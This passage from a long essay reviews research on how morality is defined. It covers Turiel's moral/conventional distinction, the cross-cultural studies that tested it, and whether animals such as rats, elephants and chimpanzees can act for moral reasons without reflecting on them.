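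They still have to show that this response explains the calling. They could count how often the others drive off each newcomer before it first calls. If newcomers that were never driven off start calling as early as the rest, copying may be enough to explain the calling. They could also watch what a finder does when the only others nearby are too weak to drive it away. If it still calls, it either has a motive besides avoiding the penalty or calls out of habit.

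If calling depends at least partly on what happens to silent eaters, the colony has a normative regularity, which has outlasted all of the colony's original members. The dining club has one too, and so do the crickets while they march. The observers could then report that the colony has a norm, but not yet that it has a morality. Hart would also want to know whether a member that the others have driven off ever sees this as deserved, and the observers have recorded nothing about that.

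## Morality defined as a special kind of judgement

Hart wanted to know how members of a group regard breaches of their own rules, and many psychologists use such attitudes to identify morality. They think people judge moral offences differently from lapses in dress or table manners. If so, researchers could identify a community's moral rules by asking its members the right questions about each rule, even if the community enforces all its rules equally strictly.

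The best-known questions come from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, a student of Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg, like Jean Piaget before him, thought that young children have only one idea of wrongness. In his account, a child under about six thinks an act is wrong if adults usually punish it. Turiel suspected that even very young children have more than one idea, and began testing this in the 1970s.

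### Hitting and pyjamas

An interviewer tells a child about a pupil who hits another for no reason, and asks whether that was wrong. The child says it was. The interviewer then asks whether hitting would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, if the head teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another place or time, such as at a school in another country. Finally, the interviewer asks why hitting is wrong. Children typically answer that it would be wrong in all these cases, because it hurts.

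In the second story, a pupil comes to school in pyjamas. The child thinks this is wrong too, but says it would be all right if the head teacher allowed it, or at a school with no rule about clothes. To explain why it is wrong, the child mentions the rule, what people expect, or the trouble the pupil will get into.

The difference between these two patterns of answers is the *moral/conventional distinction*. Turiel classed a judgement as moral if the child thought the act was wrong regardless of what any authority said, and would also be wrong in other places and at other times. He classed it as conventional if the child gave the opposite answer on both points. He also expected people to justify moral judgements by citing harm, injustice or rights, and conventional ones by citing custom, authority, punishment or the need for social order.

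Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich review this research in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, the results overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions, and most children showed the difference by age four. Kohlberg and Piaget were therefore wrong about young children, whether or not "moral" is the right name for the first pattern.

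Turiel and his followers do not classify judgements by how serious the offence is, although interviewers often ask about seriousness too and some summaries list it among the marks of a moral judgement. Stich (2019) reports in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* that participants in some studies thought it worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than for someone to steal an eraser, although they treated only the theft as a moral offence. So a severe reaction does not show that a rule is moral, and neither does a severe penalty.

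Turiel took the questions about authority and place from moral philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that a moral judgement commits a person to judging every similar case the same way. Alan Gewirth had argued that people cannot escape moral obligations by appealing to their own desires or institutional practices. But philosophers never agreed on either condition. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, argued that many moral judgements do not extend to everyone. A woman may believe she must give away half her salary without thinking her colleagues must do the same. This looks like a moral judgement, but she would fail the question about generality.

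The emphasis on harm, justice and rights came mainly from Turiel's theory of how children learn. He thought that a child who sees one pupil hit another can tell from the victim's pain that hitting is wrong, but would have to learn a rule to know that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong.

### From a test to a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that psychologists who use these questions to sort judgements are implicitly defining morality in the descriptive sense. On this definition, a person's morality is whatever that person judges in the moral way, and a group's morality is whatever its members generally judge in that way. This has an advantage over definitions by cooperation or social maintenance because it can exclude the dining club, whose members would presumably agree that diners in a club without the rule may start early.

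Some researchers forget that the definition is only descriptive. Machery and Stich complain that psychologists who have shown a judgement to be moral rather than conventional sometimes then write as if they had shown it to be true.

Stich also asks what entitles Turiel to call these judgements "moral". If the word has its ordinary meaning, Turiel needs evidence that his criteria match it, and he offers none. If it is a technical term, he can define it as he likes, but then his experiments don't show that children make moral judgements in the ordinary sense. Dahl, who wants a technical definition, could accept the second option as long as the technical sense stays close to the ordinary one.

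Stich suggests a more charitable reading, in which moral judgement is a natural kind, like gold. People could recognise typical pieces of gold long before chemists discovered what the pieces had in common, and the discovery showed that fool's gold was something else. Psychologists might likewise start from typical moral judgements, discover that independence of authority, generality and a concern with harm or rights regularly occur together, and then use this cluster to decide unclear cases. On this reading, Turiel's definition predicts that the three features will rarely occur without one another.

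That test is less of a problem for Dahl's definition. In *What We Do When We Define Morality*, he defines morality as "obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness, and justice", together with the reasoning, judgements, emotions and actions that arise from them. He builds on Turiel's work, but his definition doesn't mention authority or other places, so researchers can investigate separately how moral concerns relate to both. The word "obligatory" applies to the concern, not to any action. A person may think that we must always take others' welfare into account without thinking that we must always help them.

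Turiel defined the moral domain by judgements alone. Dahl added emotions and actions, partly to make room for research on early development, which also makes his definition easier to apply to creatures that cannot answer questions. An observer might see concern for others' welfare in an animal's behaviour, though they would find it much harder to see that the animal regards this concern as obligatory. But if a man avoids a food only because he thinks it would pollute him, his avoidance is not moral in Dahl's sense, even if he regards it as the most important rule in his life.

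### Offences without victims

The anthropologist Richard Shweder was among the first to argue that Turiel's account did not fit people outside the West. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed Hindus in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, many of whom considered it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, whatever other people thought. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these informants believed the widow was offending her dead husband's spirit. If so, they agreed with Americans that morality is about harm but disagreed about who can be harmed.

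Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) tried to rule out this reply with stories in which nobody is harmed. They interviewed 360 adults and children of high and low socioeconomic status in Brazil and the United States. In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. The interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether it was wrong, and whether it would be wrong elsewhere.

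Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral offences. Stich reports that low-status participants in both countries agreed that the acts were harmless, but said they were wrong everywhere, regardless of what any authority thought. How much an act would bother participants predicted their moral judgements better than whether they thought it was harmful.

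Other studies have also found some of these features without the others. Mordecai Nissan (1987) found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel thought calling a teacher by his first name was wrong everywhere and regardless of authority. Turiel's followers had used almost the same act as a standard example of a conventional offence. Larry Nucci and Turiel (1993) found that Orthodox Jewish children in the United States thought some religious rules did not depend on authority, although breaking them harmed nobody.

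Shaun Nichols (2002) asked Americans about disgusting table manners, such as a dinner guest spitting in his glass before drinking from it. Children judged that this would be wrong anywhere, regardless of what an authority allowed. College students also thought it would be wrong even if the host allowed it, but they did not extend that judgement to other places. This result is the hardest to reconcile with a separation between morals and manners, because the children judged breaches of etiquette the way Turiel expected them to judge hitting.

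These findings are strong evidence against the view that the three features always occur together, but they do not settle which features make a judgement moral. If harm is not required, the rule about teachers' names was part of the Arab children's morality, and the American children had moral views about spitting. If harm is required, these judgements belong to a third class, neither moral nor conventional in Turiel's sense. Haidt and Craig Joseph have accused politically liberal researchers of narrowing morality to harm and fairness, pointing out that many cultures care deeply about clothing, food and gender roles. Stich replies that nobody denies that such rules exist or that people care about them. Evidence that people care does not settle the dispute, because the dispute is over whether the rules are moral.

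Dahl says that "harmless wrongs" are not a problem for his definition, because people can connect an act with others' welfare or rights without perceiving harm to a particular person. For example, some of Haidt's participants might have thought that cleaning a bathroom with the flag wronged the people who had died for the country. It is harder to see whom the man with the chicken has wronged. A theorist could always find someone, but Dahl himself criticises the psychologist Kurt Gray for that strategy. Gray links moral judgement to perceived harm, and Dahl objects that he counts as harm nearly anything bad that could happen to anything, including dead souls and the natural environment. If harm were that broad, the claim that people condemn only harmful acts would be close to trivial.

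### Harm that authority allows

Daniel Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested the other half of the cluster by asking about acts that plainly cause harm. Earlier studies had mostly used harmful acts that a child might come across. Stich notes that even a study whose participants included psychopathic murderers in custody used acts of this kind.

In an online survey, Kelly and his colleagues asked adults about a ship's officer who gave a drunken sailor five lashes. In one version, this happened 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and nearly everyone approved of it, and in the other, it happened on a modern American ship. About half of the participants accepted the whipping in the first version, but fewer than one in ten accepted it in the second. The survey also asked about a sergeant who physically abused trainee commandos to prepare them for interrogation. Most participants thought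 this was acceptable if his superiors allowed it, but only about a tenth thought so if his superiors had forbidden it.

Kelly and colleagues concluded that people do not always think harmful acts are wrong regardless of when they happen or whether an authority permits them. However, the whipping set in the past may have seemed less unjust for reasons besides local approval. The sailor knew the penalty when he went to sea, and his captain had few other ways to keep a watchman sober. Participants may also infer from an order permitting rough training that experienced officers think it saves lives. Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, repeat their criticism that many participants thought these harms were justified.

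Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa amend Turiel's view by proposing that people regard a harmful act as universally wrong only when they think it involves injustice or violates basic rights. For example, we don't expect patients to condemn a dentist for causing pain. The amendment would be circular if "unjust" just meant "wrong wherever it happens". But in *Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021), Sousa, Allard and colleagues varied how unjust an act appeared and found that this affected whether participants regarded it as objectively wrong.

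### Seven societies, and two cities

The next large study, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015), used acts that were much harder to excuse. The 237 adults interviewed included Tsimane' and Shuar horticulturalists in South America, Yasawa islanders in Fiji, Ukrainian villagers and urban Californians. The seven stories included a rape, an unprovoked wife-beating, a theft from a stranger and a bribe that got an innocent person punished. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

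Fessler and his colleagues tested an evolutionary prediction that moral judgement is "parochial", meaning that people condemn an act less if it was distant or a local authority figure approved of it. They reasoned that condemning others can harm the person who does it, while the benefits, such as a good reputation, come mostly from people nearby. Participants in all seven societies judged the acts less bad on average when they happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority had a clear effect in four of the societies, and the other three showed weaker trends in the same direction.

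Piazza and Sousa used the same data to check how often participants who first called an act bad later stopped calling it bad. Depending on the society and the question, between 77% and 98% of the responses stayed on the bad side of the scale. Even if a change from "extremely bad" to "bad" counts as softening, most responses in every society did not soften.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that their theory never required people to find distant wrongs acceptable. They stressed that judgements mostly changed in one direction, becoming milder. By their count, the share of participants who became milder was more than four times the share who became harsher when an authority approved, more than nine times for distant times and more than eleven times for distant places. Piazza and Sousa's percentages imply a lower overall ratio, about three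 to one. When Fessler and his colleagues reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad", as their critics preferred, they still found parochialism in six of the seven societies.

Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, repeated the interviews with 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul, leaving out the rape story. They used a nine-point scale, where 1 meant "extremely bad" and 5 meant "neither good nor bad", which could register smaller changes. In Los Angeles, the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.23 for acts far away, 2.31 for acts long ago and 2.43 for acts that community leaders condoned. In Seoul, it rose from 2.01 to 2.61, 2.64 and 2.38. All these increases were statistically significant, but every average stayed well below 5.

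Fessler and his colleagues have good evidence that distance and authority soften condemnation. But Turiel asked whether an act would still be wrong, not whether it would be equally wrong, and on that question the data favour Piazza and Sousa. A person can think that a murder in ancient Rome was wrong and feel less strongly about it than about one next door. A minority did change their minds about whether the act was wrong, but a definition of a natural kind can tolerate exceptions if they are few.

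The studies in the seven societies and two cities also do not test the whole distinction between morality and convention, because all of their stories involved serious harm or injustice and none was about breaking a dress code. They show how people judge clear wrongs, but not whether they judge conventions differently. If Yasawa islanders gave the same answers about improper clothing as about theft, the questions would not separate morality from custom there, even if the islanders firmly condemned theft.

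Sousa and colleagues point out that Turiel's questions also don't show whether someone who says an act is wrong everywhere regards this as an objective fact or only as a personal opinion that covers all places. For example, a listener who dislikes a singer can want every radio station in the world to stop playing her songs and still admit that this is a matter of taste.

Researchers distinguish these attitudes by asking whether two people who disagree can both be right. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues told participants about a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by, and about two judges who disagree on whether he did wrong. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one belonged to an isolated Amazonian culture, and 3.2 when one was an extraterrestrial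 with a very different psychology.

Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants imagined the distant judge had misunderstood the case, perhaps taking the stabbing for a ritual the victim had agreed to. When they revised the stories to address such misunderstandings, most participants again thought that only one judge could be right. People may therefore hesitate to call an alien mistaken because they are unsure what it has understood, rather than because they think wrongness depends on one's species.

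### Sinnott-Armstrong's case against a common feature

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the search for a special kind of judgement fails because moral judgements share no distinctive feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out part of his case. Harm to others cannot be the common feature, because many people morally condemn cannibalism and flag-burning even when these hurt nobody, and people have moral ideals that go beyond avoiding harm. Listing more subjects besides harm would not work either, since someone's upbringing could lead him to think it morally wrong for grown men to wear shorts. Brain research has not found any activity that occurs in all moral judgements and only in them.

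Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley have also examined the feeling, force, form and function of moral judgements. They argue that each proposed feature is missing from some moral judgements or present in some non-moral ones. For instance, guilt accompanies many moral judgements about oneself, but a judgement about a tyrant who died centuries ago need not involve any. The encyclopedia also discusses defining moral judgements by the function of the social practice in which people learn to make them, but this definition has the same problem with traffic rules as other definitions by function.

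The word "moral" might still be useful, just as "game" is useful even though chess, solitaire and football may share no single feature that other activities lack. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is more damaging to the gold analogy. If he is right, psychologists who study judgements about trolley accidents cannot assume that their findings also hold for judgements about incest or ingratitude. His argument leaves open whether morality in the normative sense is unified.

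If he is right, "Do chimpanzees have a morality?" has no single answer. Researchers would have to ask separately whether chimpanzees resent harm to others, object to unequal shares, or keep to a rule even when a dominant animal lets them break it. A chimpanzee might do the first and not the third, and whether that counted as morality would depend only on how we use the word. The question about artificial minds would divide in the same way. Animal or machine morality would still be possible, but there would be no single capacity that humans have in full and other creatures must either have or lack.

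### Machery's historical invention

*Morality: A Historical Invention* (Machery, 2018) argues that some cultures invented the practice of setting certain norms apart as moral, and that children there learn it as they grow up. Members of other cultures may condemn murder just as fiercely without putting it in a different category from other serious breaches of their norms. Machery accepts that all societies have norms and that a capacity for learning and enforcing them probably evolved, but he denies that evolution also produced a special capacity for *moral* norms.

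Stich relies partly on the cross-cultural failures of Turiel's criteria and partly on language. Every language seems to have words for what one ought to do, but many appear to have no word that separates moral norms from other norms. Even where "immoral" has an accepted translation, people may use the term differently. Emma Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese participants were more likely than Westerners to apply it to uncivilised behaviour, while Westerners tied it more closely to serious harm. Stich also describes a study by Levine and colleagues, who asked Mormon, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and secular Americans which judgements in a long list were moral. The five groups differed strikingly, so the idea of a distinct moral domain varies even within one country.

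The evidence from language is weaker than it looks, because people can treat two kinds of rules differently without having names for them, just as they can speak grammatically without having a word for grammar. To show that a society lacks the distinction, researchers would have to find that its members respond to murder and to bad table manners in ways that differ only in degree. Turiel's followers have found his pattern in several nationalities and religions, which is evidence that different societies do draw the distinction, though many of the participants were children answering questions about typical offences. Machery's claim is a reasonable hypothesis about the *concept* of morality, but nobody has yet shown that the underlying difference in judgement is confined to a few cultures.

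If Machery is right that whole human societies have norms but no separate morality, a species with norms and no morality would resemble those societies in this respect. Its lack of morality would not mark a boundary between human beings and other animals. Westra and Andrews, who recommend studying norms without first deciding which are moral, would then have chosen the more basic subject. But if morality is an invention, as Machery holds, any creature that can learn from human beings could in principle learn it too. A language model trained on the writings of people who distinguish morals from manners may well reproduce the distinction, whether or not it has values of its own.

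In his 2026 encyclopedia entry, Barrett says that the boundaries of the moral are unresolved. He also notes that people often moralise arbitrary norms, which contradicts theories that reserve morality for universal principles. Yet he calls moral judgement "a uniquely human characteristic". It is hard to be confident of that while the boundaries are unresolved, since whether any animal makes moral judgements depends partly on where they lie. The claim would be safer if it covered only judgements that people state and defend in words. Stich is more sceptical, and ends by suggesting that there is no well-motivated way to divide normative judgements into moral and nonmoral ones. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, also questions whether moral judgement is a distinct kind of judgement.

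### Questions for the colony

The observers of the unknown colony cannot ask its members whether silent eating would be wrong in another colony, but they could try experiments instead. If a dominant member tolerates a silent eater, they could see whether the others still drive the eater off. They could also move a member to a colony where nobody calls, and see whether it drives off silent eaters there.

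Neither result would mean much by itself. A fish that chases every intruder from its territory will do so in any tank, whatever the other fish do, and this does not make the chasing a moral judgement. A member that stopped objecting in the new colony might have done so because it was outnumbered. Turiel's evidence was that the same child answered differently about hitting and about pyjamas. The observers would likewise need a second practice to compare, such as resting in a fixed order. If members stopped objecting to one kind of breach when a dominant member allowed it, but kept objecting to the other, the colony would have two kinds of rule.

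Even then, the observers could not say that either kind was moral. Children also gave reasons, but the observers cannot tell from the colony's behaviour whether its members object to silent eating because it deprives others of food. Under Dahl's definition, the observers could check whether finders call more readily when the others are hungry. If they do, that would be some evidence that finders are concerned for the others' welfare, but not that they regard this concern as obligatory.

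Without access to the members' judgements, then, the observers cannot tell whether the colony has a morality of this kind. The members' failure to answer Turiel's questions is not evidence that it lacks one, since human infants cannot answer them either. In the dining club, by contrast, the observers could ask a member whether it would be all right to start early if the club abolished the rule.

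## Whether a moral agent must reflect on its reasons

The children in Turiel's interviews could say why hitting is wrong. An animal that helps a companion cannot explain why, but it may have helped for a moral reason. Some philosophers define morality by motive, so they count a creature as moral if it acts for moral reasons, whatever rules its group maintains. They disagree about whether a creature can have such reasons without being able to think about them.

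### The case for requiring reflection

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think that other animals could do this, so he did not call a monkey's conduct moral when it faced danger to rescue another. But he thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if its intellect became nearly as powerful as ours.

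Darwin gave the example of a mother swallow, who may desert her late nestlings in autumn because her urge to migrate has become stronger than her urge to feed them. By the time she arrives in the south, the urge to migrate has gone. Darwin thought that if she could then picture her young dying of cold and hunger, she would feel agonies of remorse. She has the affection that remorse requires, but she cannot compare the urge that has passed with the one that lasts and wish she had acted on the lasting one.

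The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks a moral agent must be able to evaluate its own motives. In her view, an animal acting on instinct is aware of what it fears as something to avoid. A rational animal is also aware *that* it is afraid and that its fear inclines it to run, so it can ask whether it should. Korsgaard calls this capacity "normative self-government". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that the essence of morality is "the ability to form and act on judgments of what we ought to do". Monkeys and dolphins can monitor how uncertain they are, which is some awareness of their own minds, but they can do this without asking whether their motives are good.

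Korsgaard's view explains how a person can act from a sense of duty, which an appeal to kindness does not. Suppose two people look after a sick neighbour. One likes his company and would stop coming if she ceased to enjoy it. The other has grown tired of him but keeps coming because she thinks she ought to. A theory of moral motives that mentioned only sympathy would leave out the second visitor's motive.

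Many philosophers who base morality on feeling also require some reflection. David Hume thought that moral approval involves correcting one's feelings from a general point of view, and Adam Smith wanted people to approximate the feelings of an impartial observer. More recently, Beth Dixon, drawing on Aristotle, argues that moral compassion includes a judgement about whether its recipient deserves kindness. She allows animals only a "thin", nonmoral compassion.

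### Building blocks and a shared "we"

The primatologist Frans de Waal took an intermediate position. He described a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo called Krom, who tried and failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie took it down and stood it upright in front of her. De Waal thought Jakie understood what Krom wanted and cared whether she got it. Chimpanzees also hug the losers of fights they took no part in. De Waal considered such empathy and sympathy building blocks of morality.

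De Waal was still reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being, because he saw few signs that other animals judge behaviour that doesn't affect them. Such judgement is close to what Westermarck required when he said that moral emotions must be disinterested. Observers could in principle see an animal meet this condition. If apes regularly objected to wrongs against strangers, de Waal would have had a reason to change his mind, but Korsgaard would still ask whether the apes could examine their own objections.

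The psychologist Michael Tomasello has a different account of what apes lack. *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) argues that obligation began when early humans had to find food together. Two hunters who depend on each other form a "we" with a joint goal and a role for each. Both know what driving the prey requires, whoever does it. If the driver wanders off, his partner can protest in the name of the "we", and the driver can accept the protest because he belongs to it too. Tomasello thinks that larger human groups later extended this "we" to everyone who shared their culture. He thinks other apes cooperate without forming a "we".

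Children seem to recognise such commitments early. In a 2009 experiment by Maria Gräfenhain, Tomasello and colleagues, an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or merely joined in. Someone then tempted the child away with another activity. Three- and four-year-olds who had made the agreement were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy.

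A child can do this without examining her own motives, so Tomasello's condition is easier to meet than Korsgaard's. His account also explains why people feel obligated *to* someone. It explains duties to outsiders less well, since a stranger or an animal may never have been part of a "we" with the person who feels bound not to harm them.

### Rowlands's moral subjects

The philosopher Mark Rowlands begins *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (2012) with two elephants. Eleanor, the matriarch of her family, was dying and could not stand. Grace, from another family, helped her up and pushed her gently to make her walk, but Eleanor fell again. Grace cried out and stayed with her for an hour. Rowlands argues that nothing in the idea of a moral motive rules out Grace having had one, though he does not claim to know what moved her.

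If she did, Grace was what Rowlands calls a *moral subject*, a being that at least sometimes acts for moral reasons. A moral subject need not be a moral agent, because it can have a motive without being answerable for it. Rowlands imagines that his wife has secretly hypnotised him, so that whenever she says "Rosebud" he feels an irresistible desire to mop the floor. He deserves no credit for mopping, but the desire still motivates him.

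Emotions supply the moral motives in this account. Suppose Smith is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. His indignation is mistaken if she didn't snub him. It is *misguided* if she did, but was entitled to because he had behaved so badly. It avoids being misguided only if "Jones was wrong to snub me" is true. Rowlands calls an emotion *morally laden* when it is appropriate only if some moral claim is true. Smith does not have to think the claim, or even be able to think it. Grace's distress could be morally laden in the same way if its appropriateness depended on Eleanor's suffering being bad.

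Philosophers who require reflection will say that Grace's distress merely pushed her. Rowlands reconstructs their reasoning as a chain:

1. A creature that can scrutinise its motives has control over them.
2. Because it has control, it makes sense to say that it *should* act on a motive or resist it. (This step relies on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".)
3. Only motives of which this is true have a claim on the creature, and so count as moral reasons rather than mere causes.

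To challenge the chain, Rowlands invents two characters. Myshkin, named after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, hates suffering, delights in other people's happiness and acts accordingly, but he is unable to ask whether his feelings are right. Marlow, named after Joseph Conrad's narrator, can ask, and he concludes that Myshkin's feelings and actions are correct. Rowlands then supposes that unconscious processes in Myshkin reliably work out the right response, so Myshkin has good reasons for what he feels and does but cannot inspect them. Rowlands thinks it unreasonable to deny that Myshkin has moral motives.

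The defender of the chain can answer that Myshkin still has no control. Rowlands replies with a regress argument. If a motive needs something above it to control it, so does the judgement that was supposed to control it. Suppose Marlow asks himself whether he should act on his anger, and decides that he should. His mood or the people around him may have pushed him to that verdict without his noticing. He would then have no more control over his verdicts than Myshkin has over his feelings, and a further verdict on the first would have the same problem. Rowlands mentions psychologists who think that situations shape people's evaluations more than character does, but his argument doesn't depend on their being right.

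The regress shows only that reflection is not sufficient for control. Rowlands infers that it is probably not necessary either, since it turned out to be the wrong sort of thing to provide control. This inference is less secure. A steering wheel gives a sleeping driver no control over the car, but a driver who is awake still needs one. Korsgaard could say that reflection gives people some control when they also have self-restraint and friends who point out their mistakes. Someone who notices that hunger makes him harsh can put off a decision until after lunch, but Myshkin could not put it off for that reason. Still, the regress makes it harder to use control to draw a sharp line, especially as chimpanzees can also restrain their impulses.

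Rowlands's positive proposal is that a creature has moral reasons if its emotions are sensitive to what makes situations good or bad, an ideal judge like Marlow would endorse those emotions, and a reliable mechanism produces them. The second condition raises a different problem, because a researcher would have to know which emotions are correct to apply it, and Dahl wanted a definition that scientists could use without knowing this. The idea of a morally laden emotion is more useful for describing a morality, because indignation can be morally laden even when it is misguided. The idea also covers malice and resentment, so a moral subject need not be kind.

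Others doubt that Rowlands's animals act for reasons at all. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, argues that they only *respond* to moral reasons. Someone who shivers is responding to the cold, while someone who fetches a coat because it is cold is acting for a reason. The philosopher Tom Sorell also requires acting for certain kinds of reason, though he denies that the agent must be able to describe its act in moral terms. His requirement seems fair and is much weaker than Korsgaard's. Grace might well meet it, since she tried one thing after another to get Eleanor moving.

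### A rat in the water

An experiment by Nobuya Sato and colleagues (2015) shows how hard it is to identify such a motive. They put one rat in a compartment of water, which rats dislike, and its cagemate in an adjoining dry compartment. The dry rat could open a door to let the wet one out. Rats learned to do this, and they learned faster if they had been in the water before. They opened the door quickly only if there was a distressed cagemate to release. When the dry rat could also open a door to food, it usually freed its cagemate first.

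A defender of Rowlands could explain the rescue without saying that the rat makes any judgement. The rat comes to share its companion's distress through emotional contagion, an automatic process in which one animal takes on another's emotional state. On this explanation, the rat's feeling is about its companion because the process that produces the feeling reliably tracks distress in others. If the same process also makes the rat want to help, then the badness of the companion's situation motivates the rat.

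The rat may have opened the door for reasons other than concern. It may want company, although this would not by itself explain why the companion had to be in distress. It may also find the other rat's struggling unpleasant and open the door to make it stop. The remaining results fit this explanation about as well as they fit concern. A rat that has been soaked may understand what its companion is going through, or it may have learned to dread anything connected with the water. Freeing the companion first did not mean sacrificing the food either, because the rat could still get it afterwards.

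One could test these explanations by giving the rat an equally easy way to get out of sight, hearing and smell of its companion. A rat that wanted only relief would leave. If it stayed and opened the door, concern for the other rat would be the more likely explanation. The difference matters for Rowlands too, because a man who shuts his window against a neighbour's cries for help also feels distress that tracks the neighbour's, but has no motive to help.

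Even clear evidence that rats help each other out of concern would not settle whether a moral agent must reflect on its reasons. De Waal could take it as further evidence that animals have the building blocks of morality, while Korsgaard could agree that the rats are altruistic and still hold that they have never asked what they ought to do.

### Infants and people who don't stop to think

Critics of the view that moral agents must reflect on their reasons often cite humans who do not. Some researchers credit infants with a rudimentary moral sense because infants in several experiments preferred a character that had helped another to one that had hindered it. This evidence weakened when Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in dozens of laboratories and infants chose the helper only about half the time. Even a real preference would not have proved much, since infants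 might like helpers because they are pleasant or useful. Those who require reflection can also say that infants are not yet moral beings, as philosophers have traditionally said of young children.

People admire someone who jumps into a river to save a drowning child without stopping to think, and may admire her more than someone who weighed it up first. So not every moral act requires reflection. Darwin allowed for this. He counted impulsive human acts as moral because a being capable of reflection performed them. The rescuer is such a being, since she could have stopped to think and can ask afterwards whether she did right.

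Rowlands designed Myshkin to meet this reply, since Myshkin *cannot* reflect. Some real people with severe cognitive disabilities are affectionate and upset by others' pain but could not examine their motives in Korsgaard's way. It would be strange to say their kindness has no more to do with morality than a reflex does. This is a good reason to reject the strictest view, but it does not show that being kind in this way means having a moral code.

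### Having a morality and justifying one

The critics also say that the demanding view confuses what it takes to have moral attitudes with what justifies them. For Kantians, reflective self-consciousness and the law that governs it explain why moral obligations have authority over us. Smith's impartial observer and Aristotle's practical wisdom help people get their moral attitudes right. But a person can have attitudes that she has never tried to get right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such theories try to explain ordinary convictions, such as that murder is bad, and people might hold those convictions without the capacities that philosophers use to justify them.

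This is a strong objection to using Kant's theory to decide which creatures have a morality in the descriptive sense. Koonz's perpetrators had one although they could not have justified it. Korsgaard could partly answer the objection by saying that her subject is what it is to *think* that one ought to do something, whether or not the thought is correct. Wanting to help differs from thinking that one should, and a creature with no grasp of the difference could hardly treat a rule as a rule. It seems right to require some such grasp before crediting a creature with a code. But the descriptive sense doesn't require the creature to examine every motive, or to have a standard for doing so.

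Huckleberry Finn illustrates the disagreement. When he reflects, he endorses the code of the slaveholding South and condemns himself for helping Jim. A researcher who looked only for reflective judgements would record that code as his morality, while Rowlands would also count his sympathy as a moral motive. A full description of Huck would include both, although his sympathy is not a code that he holds.

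Wrage and colleagues (2024) avoid the Western theories and start from the African philosophy of ubuntu, which emphasises how people depend on one another in a community. They look for cooperative care and for respected elders who lead without force. African elephants care for calves together and rely on the knowledge of old females, so Wrage and colleagues conclude that elephants may practise the values of ubuntu without having any idea of them. The argument does not require elephants to reflect, but it identifies a moral community by values that most of us admire. A community that took good care of its members under a brutal leader would fail the test but might still have a morality, even if a bad one.

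### Whether animals are responsible

A chimpanzee called Duane used to lead females away from the group to mate with them. One of them, Lola, repeatedly misunderstood what he wanted. He beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died. Rowlands could say that Duane had bad motives but that nobody should hold him responsible. Rowlands defends separating motives from responsibility with the case of two ten-year-old English boys who planned and carried out the murder of a small child in 1993. In his view, their motives were plainly evil even if they were too young to be responsible.

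The boys do not prove Rowlands's point, because an English court did hold them responsible. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, raises a more general difficulty. On a prominent theory, people are responsible for acts that express the quality of their will (their goodwill, ill will or indifference towards others), even if they did not deliberate. If Grace acted out of concern for Eleanor, she showed goodwill and so, on this theory, was responsible for what she did. Rowlands must then either accept that some animals are responsible or explain why "acting for moral reasons" means less in their case.

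Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, accept the first option, at least for praise. They compare a woman who ran back into her burning house for her third child with Scarlett, a cat that was badly burned while rescuing her five kittens from a fire. They hold that an agent deserves praise for a right act if she did it for the reasons that make it right. Huck meets this condition although he thinks he is doing wrong. Scarlett meets it if she went back because her kittens were in danger, which is also why going back was right. Excluding her would mean requiring agents to have moral concepts, which might exclude Huck too.

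Borchert and Dewey distinguish deserving praise from being a suitable creature to praise, which removes some of the oddity, but their argument from Scarlett still depends on her motive. When the evidence fits both a more and a less charitable explanation, they recommend the more charitable one, and they say that they use such stories only as illustrations. With the rats, however, following that recommendation would mean attributing the behavior to concern rather than relief before anyone had given the rat a way to escape.

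Delon is more cautious about blame. He cites research that found people grant an animal less moral standing when they see it as harmful, so talk of wicked chimpanzees or wolves could lead people to treat them worse. He is inclined to separate two kinds of responsibility. An animal's conduct may reflect well or badly on it, as when we call a dog brave, without making the animal accountable to us. A being is accountable only if others can reasonably demand an answer from it, and Duane could not understand a demand from a human court.

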